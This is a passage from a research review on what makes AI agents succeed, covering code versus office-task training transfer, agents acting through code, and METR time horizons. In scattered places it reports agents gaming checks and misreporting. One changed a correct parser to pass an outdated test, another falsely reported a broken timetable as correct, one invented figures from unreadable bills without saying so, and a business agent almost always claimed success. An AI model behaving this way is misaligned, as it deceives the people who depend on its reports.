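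This training probably consisted only of code, though that is not entirely clear. Xiaomi labels the result as generalisation from code training, and the experiment used 120,000 environments, the same as the number of coding tasks in Xiaomi's collection of agent tasks. But Xiaomi introduces the result as an effect of the whole collection, which also includes 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tool-use tasks. The coding tasks included bugs from GitHub, technical problems from Stack Overflow that the agent solves in a terminal, and web pages for it to build.

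Xiaomi compared the model before and after reinforcement learning on code, but did not compare it with a copy trained for as long on other tasks. Before this training, the model had already learned from millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and agent work. Reinforcement learning on code may have made those skills more reliable, but the same amount of training on web search might have done so too.

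If code training also caused the gains in mathematics, part of its effect probably came from better general reasoning. The model answers these problems in one go, so persistence and skill with tools would not obviously help.

Xiaomi's training procedure suggests that the transfer has limits. Xiaomi trained separate specialist models for coding, search, general tool use, mathematics and other areas, then taught one model to imitate them all. It says it did this because improving one skill in the usual way often makes others worse. The best specialist on BrowseComp, a test of web research, had learned from examples instead of by reinforcement learning. It scored 51.7%, compared with 42.5% for the general model before that model learned from the specialists. If reinforcement learning on code had made a model excellent at web research, Xiaomi could have used that model as the specialist.

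### From office work to software

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) reversed the experiment in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 long office tasks, none of which was software engineering, and tested it on software tasks. The office tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web searches and file management, and successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

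The untrained model almost never completed one of these tasks, so reinforcement learning would have had few successes to strengthen. Mehta and colleagues therefore first used supervised training to teach it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. They then applied reinforcement learning, with the model making eight attempts at each task. The reward for each attempt was the share of the task's criteria that the final files and records met.

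| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-back tasks | Office work like the training | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
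| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line tasks | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |

The gain on Toolathlon is less surprising given that the benchmark inspired the training tasks and the team reused some of its tools. SWE-Bench Pro differs much more from those tasks.

The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is too large to be explained by a lucky set of test problems. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same model, reports 77 problems that only the trained model solved. The net gain was about 42 of 731 problems, so the trained model must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A 77 to 35 split would be very rare if the two models were equally good, and it implies a true gain of roughly 3 to 9 points. On Terminal-Bench 2, which has about 89 tasks, the 2.8-point difference is only two or three tasks and could easily be chance.

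This calculation accounts only for the choice of test problems. Mehta and colleagues trained the model once, and a second run from the same starting point might have produced a larger gain or none.

### How the trained model worked

Ritchie and colleagues measured how the two models behaved on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro problems:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of commands that look something up | 25.6 | 23.9 |
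| Retrieved text that the agent had already seen | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Average number of lines added to the code | 415.5 | 111.7 |
| Runs with at least one formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Runs with an edit after a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |

The trained model looked things up about as often but repeated itself less. It was almost twice as likely to run the project's tests or tests it had written. The drop in added lines may be less meaningful, because a few runs that add a huge file to the code can inflate an average.

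Similar changes appeared in office work. In one held-out task, every course in a student's timetable had to be second-year level. The original model noted the rule, then broke it while fixing an overloaded semester and reported that the timetable was correct. The trained model followed the rule and moved a different course. In a software task, the original model wrote a correct text parser, then changed it to pass an old test written for the previous behaviour. The trained model identified the test as out of date.

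These pairs illustrate the change but don't show how common it was. Ritchie and colleagues chose them from the tasks that only the trained model solved, and developed their categories of behaviour while reading the cases. They also used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to find where each failed attempt went wrong.

The training may simply have taught the model to make more effort. An attempt that met less than half the criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making several tool calls, using different tools and finishing normally. More effort may explain part of the gains on office tasks, where the original model sometimes produced nothing the grader could score. This explanation fits the software results less well, because after training the model looked things up slightly less often and wrote much shorter code changes.

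### Whether the office training was free of code

The training contained no software engineering, but it included some skills that software agents use. Mehta and colleagues list terminals and the command shell Bash among the kinds of work in the collection, and they saved very large tool outputs to files that the agent could search with grep, a command that finds text. Xie and colleagues found that grep accounts for 35% of the steps in which agents explore a code base on SWE-bench. Some of the gain on SWE-Bench Pro could therefore come from practice with a shell. If such practice explained the entire gain, Terminal-Bench 2 should have gained at least as much, but its gain was the smallest of all. That result is too imprecise to rule out this explanation.

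Coding habits may also have come from the supervised stage, in which the model imitated attempts by Kimi K2.6. A model that has learned to test software may check a spreadsheet in much the same way. Mehta and colleagues did not test the model after the supervised stage alone, so their results cannot separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning.

All the authors work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has a commercial interest in showing that a few hundred well-made tasks bring broad benefits. They report many of the facts that weaken a strong reading of their results, including the overlap with Toolathlon and the drop in performance with longer training. An independent replication would still be more informative than further analysis of the same run.

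Neither paper reports results on a short programming test such as LiveCodeBench, which is the biggest gap in their evidence on whether coding is a separate factor. If scores on such a test had stayed the same while SWE-Bench Pro scores rose, the improvement would clearly have come from how the agent works rather than how well it programs. The 363 office tasks probably did not teach the model much about programming. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the training helped it apply what it already knew more reliably.

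*Agent-World* (2026) trained a small model in synthetic environments. The model's largest gains were on long search and coding tasks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The coding gains would be evidence of transfer to software only if the environments involved little or no code.

### Coding tasks in new formats

In October 2026 the same group published *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), which trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,000 requests for changes to existing software and 700 terminal tasks, using reinforcement learning without a supervised stage. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the result passed (0.25 for three of twelve), but it dropped to zero if a change to existing software broke anything that had worked before.

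| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% range for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

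The gains are convincing together, though several of them could individually be due to chance. Mehta and colleagues estimated a combined gain of 7.0 points, with a range of 3.0 to 11.0, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and its revision, Terminal-Bench 4, as one benchmark. Performance also improved on benchmarks that appeared after the team had collected its training data, and in two scaffolds not used in training. On SWE-Marathon, where agents have up to ten hours to build a complete system, the number of solved tasks rose from one to five.

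These results show transfer between formats, scaffolds and task lengths, but they do not show transfer outside software, because every benchmark consists of programming or command-line work. The Terminal-Bench tests come closest, with problems from science, security and media, but the agent still solves them by typing commands and writing programs.

The model nevertheless improved in a similar way to the one in the office study. Before training, its failed attempts on DeepSWE were often nearly right, and half of them passed at least 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, it implemented almost all of the 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the specification required. Training also reduced the median number of steps on DeepSWE from 150 to 98.

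Because the model already had most of the technical knowledge, Mehta and colleagues conclude that it learned how to finish work. That is plausible for the cases they describe. But the same researchers interpreted both experiments, and both times they focused on tasks that only the trained model solved, so the similar findings don't independently confirm each other.

The coding study started with a stronger model that its developer had already specialised in code, so the model had fewer easy gains left, whatever the training. Its smaller gain on SWE-Bench Pro (4.7 points, against 5.8 from training on office work) therefore does not establish that office work is better training for software.

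### Shops, households and puzzles

If training on any long task gave a model a general ability to complete tasks, practice in one environment should help in most others. Two studies from early 2026 tested this with smaller models in simple simulated worlds, none of which involved software.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, each in one of four environments: household tasks, an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, and a science laboratory. They tested every copy in all four environments and ran each experiment three times.

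| Training | Household | Shop | Boxes | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Household | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Shop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Boxes | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| Laboratory | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

Every copy improved greatly in its own environment but got worse in the other three, by a little over four points on average. Part of this loss is forgetting, because the starting model had already trained on examples from the household, the shop and the laboratory, and a model without that training would have lost less.

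In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments at a time and found small average gains in the others. The larger models gained an average of 41 points in the environment they were trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Training on household tasks raised success on shopping tasks from 28.6% to 34.3%, whereas in the experiment by Liu and colleagues the same kind of training lowered shopping success. Both experiments used these two kinds of task, so the direction of transfer evidently depends on the model and its earlier training.

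The averages combine large gains and large losses. Training on questions that require a search engine raised success in the shop from 28.6% to 47.1%. Before this training, the model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search box, but afterwards it searched for the key details. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, reduced success in the shop to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list.

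These results count against a strong agentic factor that rises with any agent training. Agents trained on searching carried over a specific skill that shopping also required, and agents trained on BabyAI carried over a bad habit. The office study's training was far more varied, with 27 categories of work and many combinations of tools, so a habit that suited only one of them would have brought little reward. Liu and colleagues found some direct evidence that variety helps. When they added irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training, success in the other environments rose by 6% to 43% relative to training without it.

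### Which explanation fits best

These experiments give little support to the idea that a separate coding ability makes agents successful. Training on short programming exercises did little to improve software agents in the study by Xie and colleagues, and training on office tasks improved software agents without teaching software engineering. MiMo's results are the best evidence for the idea, but long coding tasks train persistence and tool use as well as programming.

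A modest form of agentic ability fits the evidence better. It looks like a set of habits, such as checking results and keeping track of the original requirements, that a model can learn in one kind of work and apply in another. These habits seem to transfer when the training is varied and the two kinds of work use similar tools. This would explain why training on office tasks improved performance on software tasks, while training in grid worlds reduced performance on shopping tasks.

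Improved general ability is still a plausible explanation for these results. It would account for MiMo's reported gains in mathematics and reasoning, and it can't be ruled out in the office study, whose published scores cover only tool use and software. If that study had also reported mathematics scores, a gain on SWE-Bench Pro alone would have suggested that working habits were responsible, while equal gains in both would have suggested general ability.

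The results also don't rule out that code matters as a tool. The office agents had a shell during training, and software agents do nearly all their work through one. Learning to handle files and commands may be most of what the two had in common. If so, the office training would have done much less for an agent that answers customers through a fixed menu of actions. But the gain of 5.3 points on τ²-bench, where agents work through set tools, suggests that something else transferred too.

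### The missing experiment

Nobody in these studies trained one copy of a model on coding and a matched copy on other work, then tested both copies on both kinds of task. Ritchie and colleagues list as a limitation that their study did not include an equal amount of software training. Without that comparison, a developer cannot tell whether an office agent would improve more from a thousand more training tasks on spreadsheets or on bug reports.

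In *MCP-Universe RL*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, on software, web research and general tool use, with identical settings. Success rose from about 11% to 43% on software, from 22% to 52% on research and from 48% to 55% on tool use. All three models also learned to investigate longer before answering. But Luo and colleagues report each model's progress only on the kind of task it was trained on, so it is unknown whether the software model also became better at research.

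*OpenVisTool* (2026) already applied the full design to tasks with images. It fine-tuned copies of one model on each of five kinds of visual task and tested every copy on all five. Each kind of training raised the overall score, but some worsened performance on other kinds of task. For example, a habit of repeatedly zooming in on small regions helped the model find details but hurt when it had to understand a full page.

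For coding, training four copies of a model on different tasks would be enough to tell the explanations apart. One would train on short programming exercises, one on long software tasks, and one on long office tasks with fixed tools and no shell. The fourth would train on short reasoning problems without code, to show how much any extra training helps. The office tasks would need careful design, because an agent with a shell could solve almost any of them by programming. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a suitable method, which produced 4,417 tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, that an agent can solve only by calling the tools provided.

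The explanations predict different gains, over and above those of the copy that practised reasoning:

| Explanation | Programming exercises, tested on office work with fixed tools | Programming exercises, tested on office work with a shell | Long software tasks, tested on office work with fixed tools | Long office tasks, tested on software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | None | None | None | None |
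| Separate coding ability | Gain | Gain | Gain | None |
| Agentic ability | None | None | Gain | Gain |
| Code as the tool | None | Gain | None | None |

The four kinds of practice would have to use the same amount of computing power, and the starting model would have to succeed equally often at each, since a model learns little from tasks that are always too hard or too easy. Every copy of the model should also take a short programming test and a reasoning test. Otherwise, if the programming exercises didn't make the model a better agent, the reason might only be that they hadn't improved its programming.

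Each of the four kinds of training would also need about eight runs, or 32 in total, to give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two kinds. This assumes that scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of two points. Mehta and colleagues used 64 high-end processors for a single run of the office training, so the experiment would be much more practical with a model the size of gpt-oss-20b.

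## How agents use code to do work that is not programming

If agents work by writing code, programming ability could matter even when the job is to check invoices or design a logo. This depends on whether writing code makes agents more successful, and on whether, among agents that work this way, the better programmers succeed more often.

### One task done in three ways

Suppose a company wants to know which of its 300 invoices are not fully paid. One spreadsheet lists the invoices, and another lists the payments in a different order.

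An agent that can use only the mouse and keyboard works from screenshots. For each invoice, it reads the number, switches to the payments, searches for that number and reads the amount. At four actions per invoice, 300 invoices take 1,200 actions. If each action has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%. A skilled clerk would type a lookup formula into the spreadsheet instead, but that formula is already a small program.

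An agent with fixed tools might have one that reads the invoice list and another that looks up a single payment by its invoice number. It would need 301 calls, one for the list and 300 for the payments, and the model would have to compare the amounts itself. A tool that compared two lists would need only one call, but a developer would have to foresee the need for it.

An agent that can program would load both files and run something like this:

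```
paid = {}
for p in payments:
    paid[p["invoice"]] = float(p["amount"])
for i in invoices:
    if paid.get(i["invoice"]) != float(i["amount"]):
        print(i["invoice"])
```

The variable `paid` stores every payment under its invoice number, so the model does not have to keep track of 300 amounts. The second loop makes all 300 comparisons and prints the number of any invoice whose payment is missing or different. If the amounts in the payments file contain commas, the program stops with the message "could not convert string to float: '1,200.00'". The agent then adds a command to remove the commas and reruns the program. The job takes three steps, including a first look at the files.

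A program can also be wrong without producing an error message. If a customer pays an invoice in two instalments, the second payment overwrites the first in `paid`, and the program lists the invoice as not fully paid. A clerk looking at the rows would probably notice both payments. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of the uses of code in agents, counts silent errors like this among the risks of acting through code.

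Programs can also operate the screen. *OpenGCUA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used to copy an email draft from the screen, compare it with a saved version, and click Send only if they matched. A fixed list of clicks could not include that condition.

### The same tools in three formats

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this approach, which they call CodeAct, in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. They gave 17 models the same tools but varied whether the models had to call them in Python, in JSON (a structured format for exchanging data), or in a fixed pattern of text.

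In one experiment, models wrote their actions in Python, text or JSON. Each action could contain only a single tool call, so Python's loops and variables were no help, and any advantage for Python had to come from the models' familiarity with code. Python was the best format for eight models, text for five and JSON for four, so familiarity gave at most a small advantage.

The other experiment had 82 harder tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing, most of which required several tools. Models could now write complete programs, and they had up to ten turns to find the answer. These are some of the success rates:

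| Model | Python | JSON | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 74.4% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 67.1% | 56.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude 2 | 54.9% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 51.2% | 26.8% | 20.7% |
| Claude Instant | 20.7% | 31.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 11.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The newer GPT-4 needed an average of 5.5 turns with Python and 7.6 with JSON. Its success rate was 20.7 points higher with Python than with text, but with only 82 tasks, the true difference is probably between 6 and 35 points. The tools were the same in every format, so this is good evidence that loops and variables help a capable model with work other than programming.

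Python's advantage grew with the models' overall ability. This could mean that acting through code takes skill, but models that fail almost every task in any format also have little room to show a gain.

The results for CodeLlama count against a simple link between coding skill and agent success. CodeLlama-34B beat Llama-2-70B-chat on HumanEval in Ruan and colleagues' data, yet it did worse here even when both models acted through Python. It got 17.3% of the single tool calls right, compared with 35.6% for Llama-2-70B-chat. The Llama model is twice as large and probably has more general ability, which seems to have mattered more than specialised training on code.

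Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained a small Llama 2 model on ordinary conversations and about 7,000 examples of agents acting through Python. The model then scored 25.5% on MiniWoB++, a set of simple computer tasks in which the agent acts through text. AgentLM, a model of the same size trained to act through text, scored 28.9%. Training with code helped almost as much as training with text, so the model had probably learned more than how to write Python.

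### A coding agent with a browser

If code is a general tool, an agent built for software should need few changes to do other work. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* tested this with OpenHands-Versa, an extension of the coding agent OpenHands. OpenHands could already run shell commands and Python, edit files and read the text of web pages. OpenHands-Versa adds a browser that shows the model screenshots of pages, a search service, and a tool that converts PDFs, slides and other files into plain text. It also regularly prompts the model to review its progress and plan the next steps.

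With Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands-Versa beat the best earlier published results by 9.1 points on SWE-Bench Multimodal (software problems with images), 1.3 points on GAIA and 9.1 points on TheAgentCompany. Some of these gains came from using a newer model. Running both agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet isolates the effect of the additions:

| Benchmark | OpenHands | OpenHands-Versa |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Multimodal | 31.7% | 31.3% |
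| GAIA | 37.2% | 51.2% |
| TheAgentCompany | 26.3% | 30.9% |

The developers did not test a version without the code tools, so these results cannot show how much code contributed. They show what an agent that can already program gains from better access to facts that better programming would not have supplied. On GAIA, searches made up 40% of the agent's tool calls, and changing only the search service raised success on a separate set of GAIA questions from 57.0% to 64.2%.

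### People and agents doing the same work

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of how people and agents work. The researchers used the O*NET database to find 287 occupations with work that an agent could do on a computer. They then chose 16 tasks to represent five skills: data analysis, engineering, computation (mostly routine financial and administrative work), writing and design. They took most of the tasks from TheAgentCompany and created others, such as designing a company's web page.

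For each task, the team hired three people with relevant experience through the freelance marketplace Upwork, 48 in all. These workers could use any software they liked, and about a quarter of their recorded workflows involved AI tools. The four agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent attempted every task, making 64 attempts in all.

The team recorded people's clicks, keystrokes and screens, and collected equivalent records for the agents. Software divided each record wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged pieces that belonged together and named the purpose of each step, such as "clean the data" or "make the slides". The team could then compare a person using Excel with an agent writing Python.

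At this level, people and agents worked in similar ways. About 75% of their steps matched, rising to 84% between agents that reached the end of the task and people who worked without AI. They differed in how they carried out each step. When a person had used a program, 34.9% of the smaller steps matched the agent's, compared with 7.1% when the person had not.

Wang, Shao and colleagues report that agents used programs in 93.8% of their work. That is 60 of the 64 attempts, so the figure appears to be the share of attempts in which the agent wrote any program, not the share of work done in code. They add that some agents that wrote no program had got stuck looking for files before the main work began.

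Agents used code even for visual work. OpenHands with GPT-4o designed the company's web page by drawing an image with a Python library, while OpenHands with Claude wrote the page in HTML. Agents sometimes used code to get around a tool they could not operate well. In one task, ChatGPT Agent tried to use the design program Figma, spent many steps working out the controls, and went back to writing code.

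### Where the agents failed

Wang, Shao and colleagues report that the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 points below people's, although their detailed scores imply a slightly wider range of 31.6 to 50.1. The gap varied greatly between skills:

| Skill | People | Average of the agents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% | 30.2 |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% | 66.7 |
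| Computation | 71.5% | 49.3% | 22.2 |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% | 29.8 |
| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% | 31.1 |

Agents did worst at engineering, the skill closest to programming. Skill at writing code was evidently not enough for these tasks, which required agents to set up software, start servers and use the company's internal websites. ChatGPT Agent had particular trouble reaching the websites. There were only four engineering tasks, so the exact figures mean little.

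Many other failures happened in the steps before or after coding. Agents had trouble reading scanned bills, and one invented plausible numbers, put them in a spreadsheet and did not mention the problem. Another could not extract figures from the company reports it had received, so it searched the web for other copies. Agents also failed when converting their work from formats that suit programs, such as HTML, into Word documents or PowerPoint slides.

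Two small demonstrations support this diagnosis, since the agents succeeded without becoming better programmers. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it could not navigate the company's folders. After a person collected the files for it, Manus finished the analysis correctly, and the work took 68.7% less time than it took a person alone. In the task with scanned bills, an agent succeeded after receiving a description of how a person had done it, which was to read the bills one at a time and then combine the results.

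On tasks that both agents and people completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time. OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39 per task, depending on the model, compared with $24.79 for a person. Agents also took far fewer actions, but the count exaggerates the difference because writing an entire file can count as one action for an agent.

### Three classes of task

Wang, Shao and colleagues propose dividing work between people and agents according to how easily a program can do it.

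| Class | Examples | Proposed approach |
|---|---|---|
| Readily programmable | Cleaning a spreadsheet, coding a web page | Give it to an agent |
| Half programmable | Designing a logo, producing a Word report | Build better programming routes, or teach agents to use people's software |
| Less programmable | Copying figures from photographed bills | Leave it to people until models see better |

A fixed procedure reliably gives the right result in a readily programmable task, and processing 10,000 rows takes little more effort than processing ten. Half-programmable tasks can be done with code, but not through the tools that people normally use. For example, an agent might write a report in a simple text format and then convert it to Word, possibly losing some of the layout. Less programmable tasks depend on perception. One person in the study tried to write a program to read the bills, but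 was unhappy with the results and gave up.

What agents can do with code depends on the available software and models. If Figma let programs control more of its functions, some design work would become easy to do with code. If a model could read bills reliably, only a simple calculation would remain.

The study does not test whether the classes predict success. Relative to people, agents did about as well on design as on data analysis, although cleaning and analysing data is much easier to program than designing a logo. An agent can still fail an easily programmed task if it cannot find the files or misunderstands the request. The agents miscalculated in 37.5% of the data analysis cases, and Wang, Shao and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to wrong assumptions about the instructions.

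### Taking code away

Several 2026 studies compare agents with and without code, or come close to it. Zhou and colleagues used tasks from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with longer office and desktop work. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), it contains 108 workflows, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours. Zhou and colleagues ran 82 of these tasks, leaving out those that require the internet. They tested three models with the mouse and keyboard only, then with a shell as well, and finally with Python programs that could combine the two. These are the average scores out of 100, with partial credit:

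| Model | Mouse and keyboard | With a shell | With programs combining both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 56.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 63.2 |

Adding the shell raised scores by an average of 19.8 points, and combining everything in one program added another 6.1. With the shell, agents could already write scripts, but they had to decide the order of clicks and commands before seeing any results. The shell also gave them direct access to files, so the 19.8-point gain reflects file access as well as programming.

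Zhou and colleagues also compared mouse and keyboard with their full system on eight models. The average score rose from 45.3 to 64.9, and the number of steps fell by about half. The full system also let models choose when to look at the screen and gave them a task list, so code was not the only change.

The weaker models gained the most. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 67.1 to 75.7, while GLM-5.3-Flash's rose from 29.6 to 64.9. Letting the agents program reduced the standard deviation of the eight scores from 13.9 points to 6.0, but it should have increased it if programming skill were a major source of the differences between these agents. The weaker models were probably poor at operating a screen but good enough at programming to avoid using one.

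*OS-Helix* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to use both the screen and code. The model completed 62.75% of tasks on an updated version of OSWorld, but only 52.13% with code disabled. This is the most direct test of removing code, but it may overstate the effect, because a model trained to rely on code has had less practice working without it.

Yang and colleagues also found that access to code does not always help. When they gave a code tool to a model that had trained mainly on screens, its success rate fell from about 34% to 32%, a difference that could be chance. Early in reinforcement learning, their own model used more and more code while its performance got worse. They traced this to a flaw in the training method, which gave long pieces of code more influence than short clicks, and they corrected it.

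Agents can often work without seeing the screen. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Computer Use*, let models use code, the mouse with screenshots, and the accessibility interface, which describes buttons and text fields in words for software such as screen readers. GPT-5.4 scored 66.1% on the original OSWorld without the mouse and screenshots, and 65.6% with them. The team did not remove code, so the results do not show how much the agent depended on it.

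Models also differed in how they operated the desktop. GPT-5.4 made 80% of its desktop calls through the accessibility interface, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% of its desktop calls through screenshots and the mouse. Claude still scored higher, at 71.6%.

In *CUAWright* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fully completed 10 of the 30 OSWorld 2.0 tasks on which it used only the terminal (33%) and 19 of the 75 on which it also used the mouse or keyboard (25%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Even a larger difference would be hard to interpret, because an agent is likely to stay in the terminal when a task is easy to program.

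### Coding agents in business software

People already use coding agents for work other than programming. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) mentions reports of people using them for tax returns, written content and personal notes. These reports show that people find the agents worth trying, but not how often the agents do the work correctly.

Ivanov and colleagues tested an agent by giving it only a shell and asking it to run a fictional company through Odoo, a program that manages orders, stock, purchasing and staff. A typical task was to fill two orders for chairs within a budget and a deadline while keeping a minimum profit margin. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios but did much worse as the number of constraints grew.

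Some of its programs ran without errors but did the wrong thing. When the agent was told to buy only from American suppliers, it selected companies with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, although the database recorded each company's country. Another time, it assumed that water-damaged circuit boards must be in a fridge, searched the database for a fridge, found none, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. The agent almost always reported success. The software produced an error message when a command was badly formed, but not when a purchase broke company policy.

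Ivanov and colleagues conclude that these failures had little to do with raw coding ability, but one of their results suggests coding skill still mattered. GPT-5 made business plans as good as Claude's or better, yet scored lower because it made more mistakes when calling Odoo's functions. The comparison covers only two models and 20 scenarios, so it is weak evidence that programming skill can make one agent outperform another, particularly when the software is unfamiliar and poorly documented.

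### When better programming still matters

These studies are good evidence that code is useful to agents in office work. They are much weaker evidence that better programming skill makes a better agent, because more skill may stop making a difference once an agent can program well enough.

Suppose an office task requires one program, and two agents each have a 60% chance of getting everything else right. If they write a working program 40% and 80% of the time, they complete 24% and 48% of such tasks. If they write one 97% and 99% of the time, they complete about 58% and 59%, so the better programmer has almost no advantage.

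The advantage can return in long tasks. If the job requires 30 programs and every one must work, the chance of success is 0.97³⁰ = 40% for one model and 0.99³⁰ = 74% for the other. Error messages reduce this difference by giving the agent a chance to correct its mistakes, but they do not help when a program runs and gives the wrong answer. In those cases, skill at checking results may matter more than skill at writing code.

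If better programmers outperformed equally able models, but lost that lead when they could not write programs, that would suggest coding skill still matters. When the models cannot write programs, they should have fixed tools that can reach the same files, as in the CodeAct experiment. Otherwise, their success might drop because they lost access to the files.

If the models that program better did not outperform the others in either version, all the models would probably already program well enough that more coding skill would not help with those tasks.

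Zhou and colleagues have run eight models with and without code, so an easy first step would be to add scores for each model's programming and general ability. But with only eight models, the correlation between programming ability and the gain from code, controlling for general ability, would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

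## Results outside software and what they imply

If agents succeed because of programming ability, they should do best at work that a program can carry out, and the best coding models should lead in that work. Testing this requires results from outside software, where agents have had much less practice and there are fewer benchmarks.

### Time horizons in different kinds of work

Scores from different fields are hard to compare, because 60% on a hard test can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gets around this with the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length means how long a skilled person takes, not how long the agent runs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the estimate comes from fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures. Leaving out an allowance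 for guessing, the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes on software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons were about 50 times shorter on desktop and website tasks (METR's figures range from 40 to 100 times). By the formula, an agent with a 100-minute horizon completes 88% of ten-minute tasks, while one with a horizon 50 times shorter, or two minutes, completes 20%.

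In this comparison, models did about as well on science questions as on software tasks, even though science questions require no programming and no long chain of actions. Computer use, not software, was the outlier. Performance on it was about two years behind but improving at a similar rate.

One possible cause is poor tooling. METR cites OSWorld, which traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, a set of website tasks in which the agent can read each page's structure as text, so clicking cannot be the whole explanation. Software agents also work over many steps, so a lack of agentic ability does not explain the gap by itself either. The idea of code as a tool fits better, since a software agent acts by typing commands, which language models do well.

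The 50-fold gap probably exaggerates the difference in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. The 50-fold gap, from two minutes to 100, consists of a 15-fold increase up to 30 minutes and a 3.3-fold increase after that. If desktop tasks follow the same pattern, only the second increase reflects much of a difference in ability. Nobody has established that they do, because Fithian's data cover only software.

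### How the gap has changed

Software horizons have grown much longer since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that METR's horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. However, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that systematic errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though they would barely change the doubling time.

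Computer use has improved a lot as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

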